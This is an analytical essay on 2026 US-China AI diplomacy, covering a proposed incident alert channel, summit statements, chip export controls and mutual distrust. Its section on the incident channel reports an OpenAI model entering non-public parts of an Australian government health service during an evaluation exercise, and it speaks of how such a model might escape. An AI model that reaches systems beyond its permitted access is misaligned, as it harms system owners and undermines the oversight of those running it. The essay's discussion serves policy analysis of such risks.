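Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. The state broadcaster CCTV said He and Bessent led the dialogue. China's commerce ministry described it as the first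 held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in the trade talks could make it easier for China to bring up chips later, even if the Americans want to keep them out.

Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. By the next day both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, but in separate statements with slightly different wording, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while China called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised one "in November 2026".

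The American name for the dialogue uses "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so it does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over ASI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese statement did not use it. The difference is small, but two governments that can't agree on a name for the technology will have more trouble agreeing on what counts as an incident.

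At the summit, the two countries also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This may matter as much as the AI channel, since an AI incident that looked like an attack would quickly involve the armed forces.

### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump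 and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, in a meeting of about an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran. Washington may count this as the exchange, but it was too short for much technical work.

The two governments describe the result differently. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the promise once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only "major military actions". The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says only that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention military AI, the dialogue or the incident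 channel.

These differing accounts could later give each side a reason to distrust the other, even if neither sets out to cheat. If China fielded drones that choose their own targets, an American official who remembered the broader version would see a broken promise, while a Chinese official might think that China had never made one. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

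### What each government suspects

China's main complaint is that the United States asks for cooperation on AI while trying to hold China back. On this view, American officials talk about safety partly to make containment look responsible. A China Daily editorial on 12 November, a week before the Shenzhen meeting, contrasted Bessent's call for dialogue with American limits on high-tech exports and said Washington's words and actions did not match. The editorial still supported talks and called for the two countries to put cooperation first and compete within limits.

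Chinese officials also worry about what safety measures might reveal or control. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China could track their users or be switched off from abroad. American lawmakers had proposed making exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Verification could raise the same suspicion, because many proposals for it rely on similar features. A location tracker meant to help inspectors find smuggled chips may look like a spying tool to the country being inspected.

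Chinese opinion is mixed. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" after the May summit. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in September that working-level contacts could make the improvement in relations last. Both statements came soon after friendly summits, when Chinese institutions had good reason to sound hopeful.

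American officials worry that China will use safety talks to win concessions on chips or to catch up. Their public statements support the worry about chips only indirectly. They said before Geneva that technology controls were not negotiable, and two years later they kept chips out of the New York talks. They have expressed their fear of losing the race much more explicitly. In June 2026 Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 9 September, less than two weeks before he proposed the alert system, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

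The official who leads the talks also describes losing the AI race as the worst possible outcome. A government can want both to win the race and to avoid accidents along the way, but one that fears losing this much is unlikely to make large concessions.

Washington is also wary of what the dialogue might become. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. When a reporter asked whether a two-country dialogue was closer to the American model, China's foreign ministry repeated its support for the UN and said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026).

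### Chip controls and other sources of distrust

Several rounds of talks have coincided with moves that the other side could see as hostile.

| Meeting | Result | What happened around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint statement | The United States announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors on the same day |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans to control the use of nuclear weapons | The United States tightened chip controls two weeks later, and China banned mineral exports |
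| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to start a dialogue | Both countries had eased some export controls |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Bessent had warned about China winning the race |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By Bessent's account, humans to be involved in military decisions | An American rule on remote use of chips took effect on the same day |

The November rule closed a gap in the controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips but let them rent time on those chips in data centres abroad. From 19 November, exporters need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten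 Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

American officials have security reasons for the rule, which do not depend on wanting China to stay poor or weak. If they think Chinese AI could soon threaten American networks, renting China the chips to build it makes little sense. Bessent said after Shenzhen that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that an American lead was the best defence. But the controls also give Chinese officials a concrete reason to believe that the United States wants to stop their country from developing. Promises about safety can't easily outweigh that, because the controls harm China every day and the promises have yet to produce a visible benefit.

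The timing may look more deliberate from Beijing than it was. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the talks, but the Commerce Department writes the chip rules, and he had openly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about them. Robert Jervis thought that governments often see a rival as more centralised and coordinated than it is. American officials can make the same mistake when they treat a Chinese company's behaviour as state policy.

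Accusations of copying create a similar problem. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A company can train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. An American official who believes the accusation will hesitate to tell Chinese counterparts how American laboratories test their models. Bessent's list for the dialogue includes such tests, although Bucknall and colleagues had already judged them risky to share with a rival. China's public summary did not list them.

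Suspicion has also fallen on companies caught between the two countries. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with a woman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she was a Chinese agent, and China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear. Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks. Bessent said that the presidents did not discuss the matter.

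The two governments are also building separate groups. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai and open to other countries. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips, with partners such as Japan and South Korea. An American official would have some reason to see WAICO as an attempt to write global rules around Chinese interests, and a Chinese official would have some reason to see Pax Silica as an effort to organise the chip industry against China.

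Disputes over chips seem to have kept the talks shallow, but they have not ended them. Two days after the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions, Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had not met any other foreign leader at the airport since taking power in 2012. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the restrictions to test the improvement in relations, but not necessarily to end it.

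George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thinks the two countries may want to begin with something easy, such as farm trade, because early results can build trust. That is plausible for officials who have never worked together. But in Kydd's model of reassurance, a country that planned to cheat would also take a small first step, so the promises made in Lima and Shenzhen are poor evidence of good faith. Easing the chip controls would be stronger evidence, which is partly why Washington is reluctant to do it.

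### What an incident channel could do

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese government system, investigators who found an American AI there might reasonably have suspected an attack.

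A prompt warning could help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials see a 50% chance that the intrusion is an attack rather than an accident. They believe Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents and would send a false one as cover for 30% of attacks. If a warning arrives, their estimate of the chance of an attack falls to (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 25%. If they thought Washington was equally likely to send a warning in either case, their estimate would stay at 50%.

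The channel could also make silence more alarming. With the same numbers, if no warning arrives, the officials' estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 50% to (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 88%. Without a channel, they would have expected no warning and stayed at 50%. But an accident could still produce silence if the developer didn't notice it or waited to tell its own government. A channel between governments therefore needs companies that detect incidents quickly and are required to report them.

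The two governments have not published who will staff the line, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one. EconoTimes describes an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. The unofficial talks in Dubai covered some of these questions, so officials could build on that work.

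Staffing is difficult because responsibility for AI is scattered across many agencies in both countries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute, from the National Security Agency to the State Department. None is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or conducting diplomacy with China. At least eight Chinese bodies are involved, including the internet regulator, the intelligence service and the armed forces. Finance officials can arrange a dialogue, but an overnight alert has to reach someone who understands both AI and cyberattacks and has the authority to act.

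A hotline for AI alerts also depends on someone answering it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary. A government that is angry, or still deciding what to say, may leave an AI alert unanswered too. Regular tests of the hotline would at least rule out technical faults as an excuse, and they would give the staff on each side some experience of dealing with each other before an emergency.

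A convincing warning may require details that a government would rather keep secret. To show that an intrusion was an accident, American officials might have to explain what the model was doing, how it escaped and what it could do. This could reveal the abilities of a model unknown outside its laboratory, along with weaknesses China could exploit. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with technical information that is not sensitive. That would be sensible for routine exchanges, but the worst accidents are likely to involve the most sensitive models.

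Even a channel that worked perfectly would not remove the main motive for a preventive attack. Governments would use it to report accidents, but a government that fears defeat wants to know how close its rival is to ASI and what the rival intends to do with it. An honest alert could even increase that fear by revealing how capable the rival's system had become. The channel also gives neither side a way to look for hidden programmes or check a promise about military AI, and it falls far short of the joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose.

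Britain wants to bring more countries into a similar arrangement. Andy Burnham's speech *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. He plans to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. It will be hard to persuade Washington to accept independent checks, since it has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and China would rather work through the UN. Agreement on disclosing incidents should be easier, because the US and China have already accepted the idea between themselves.
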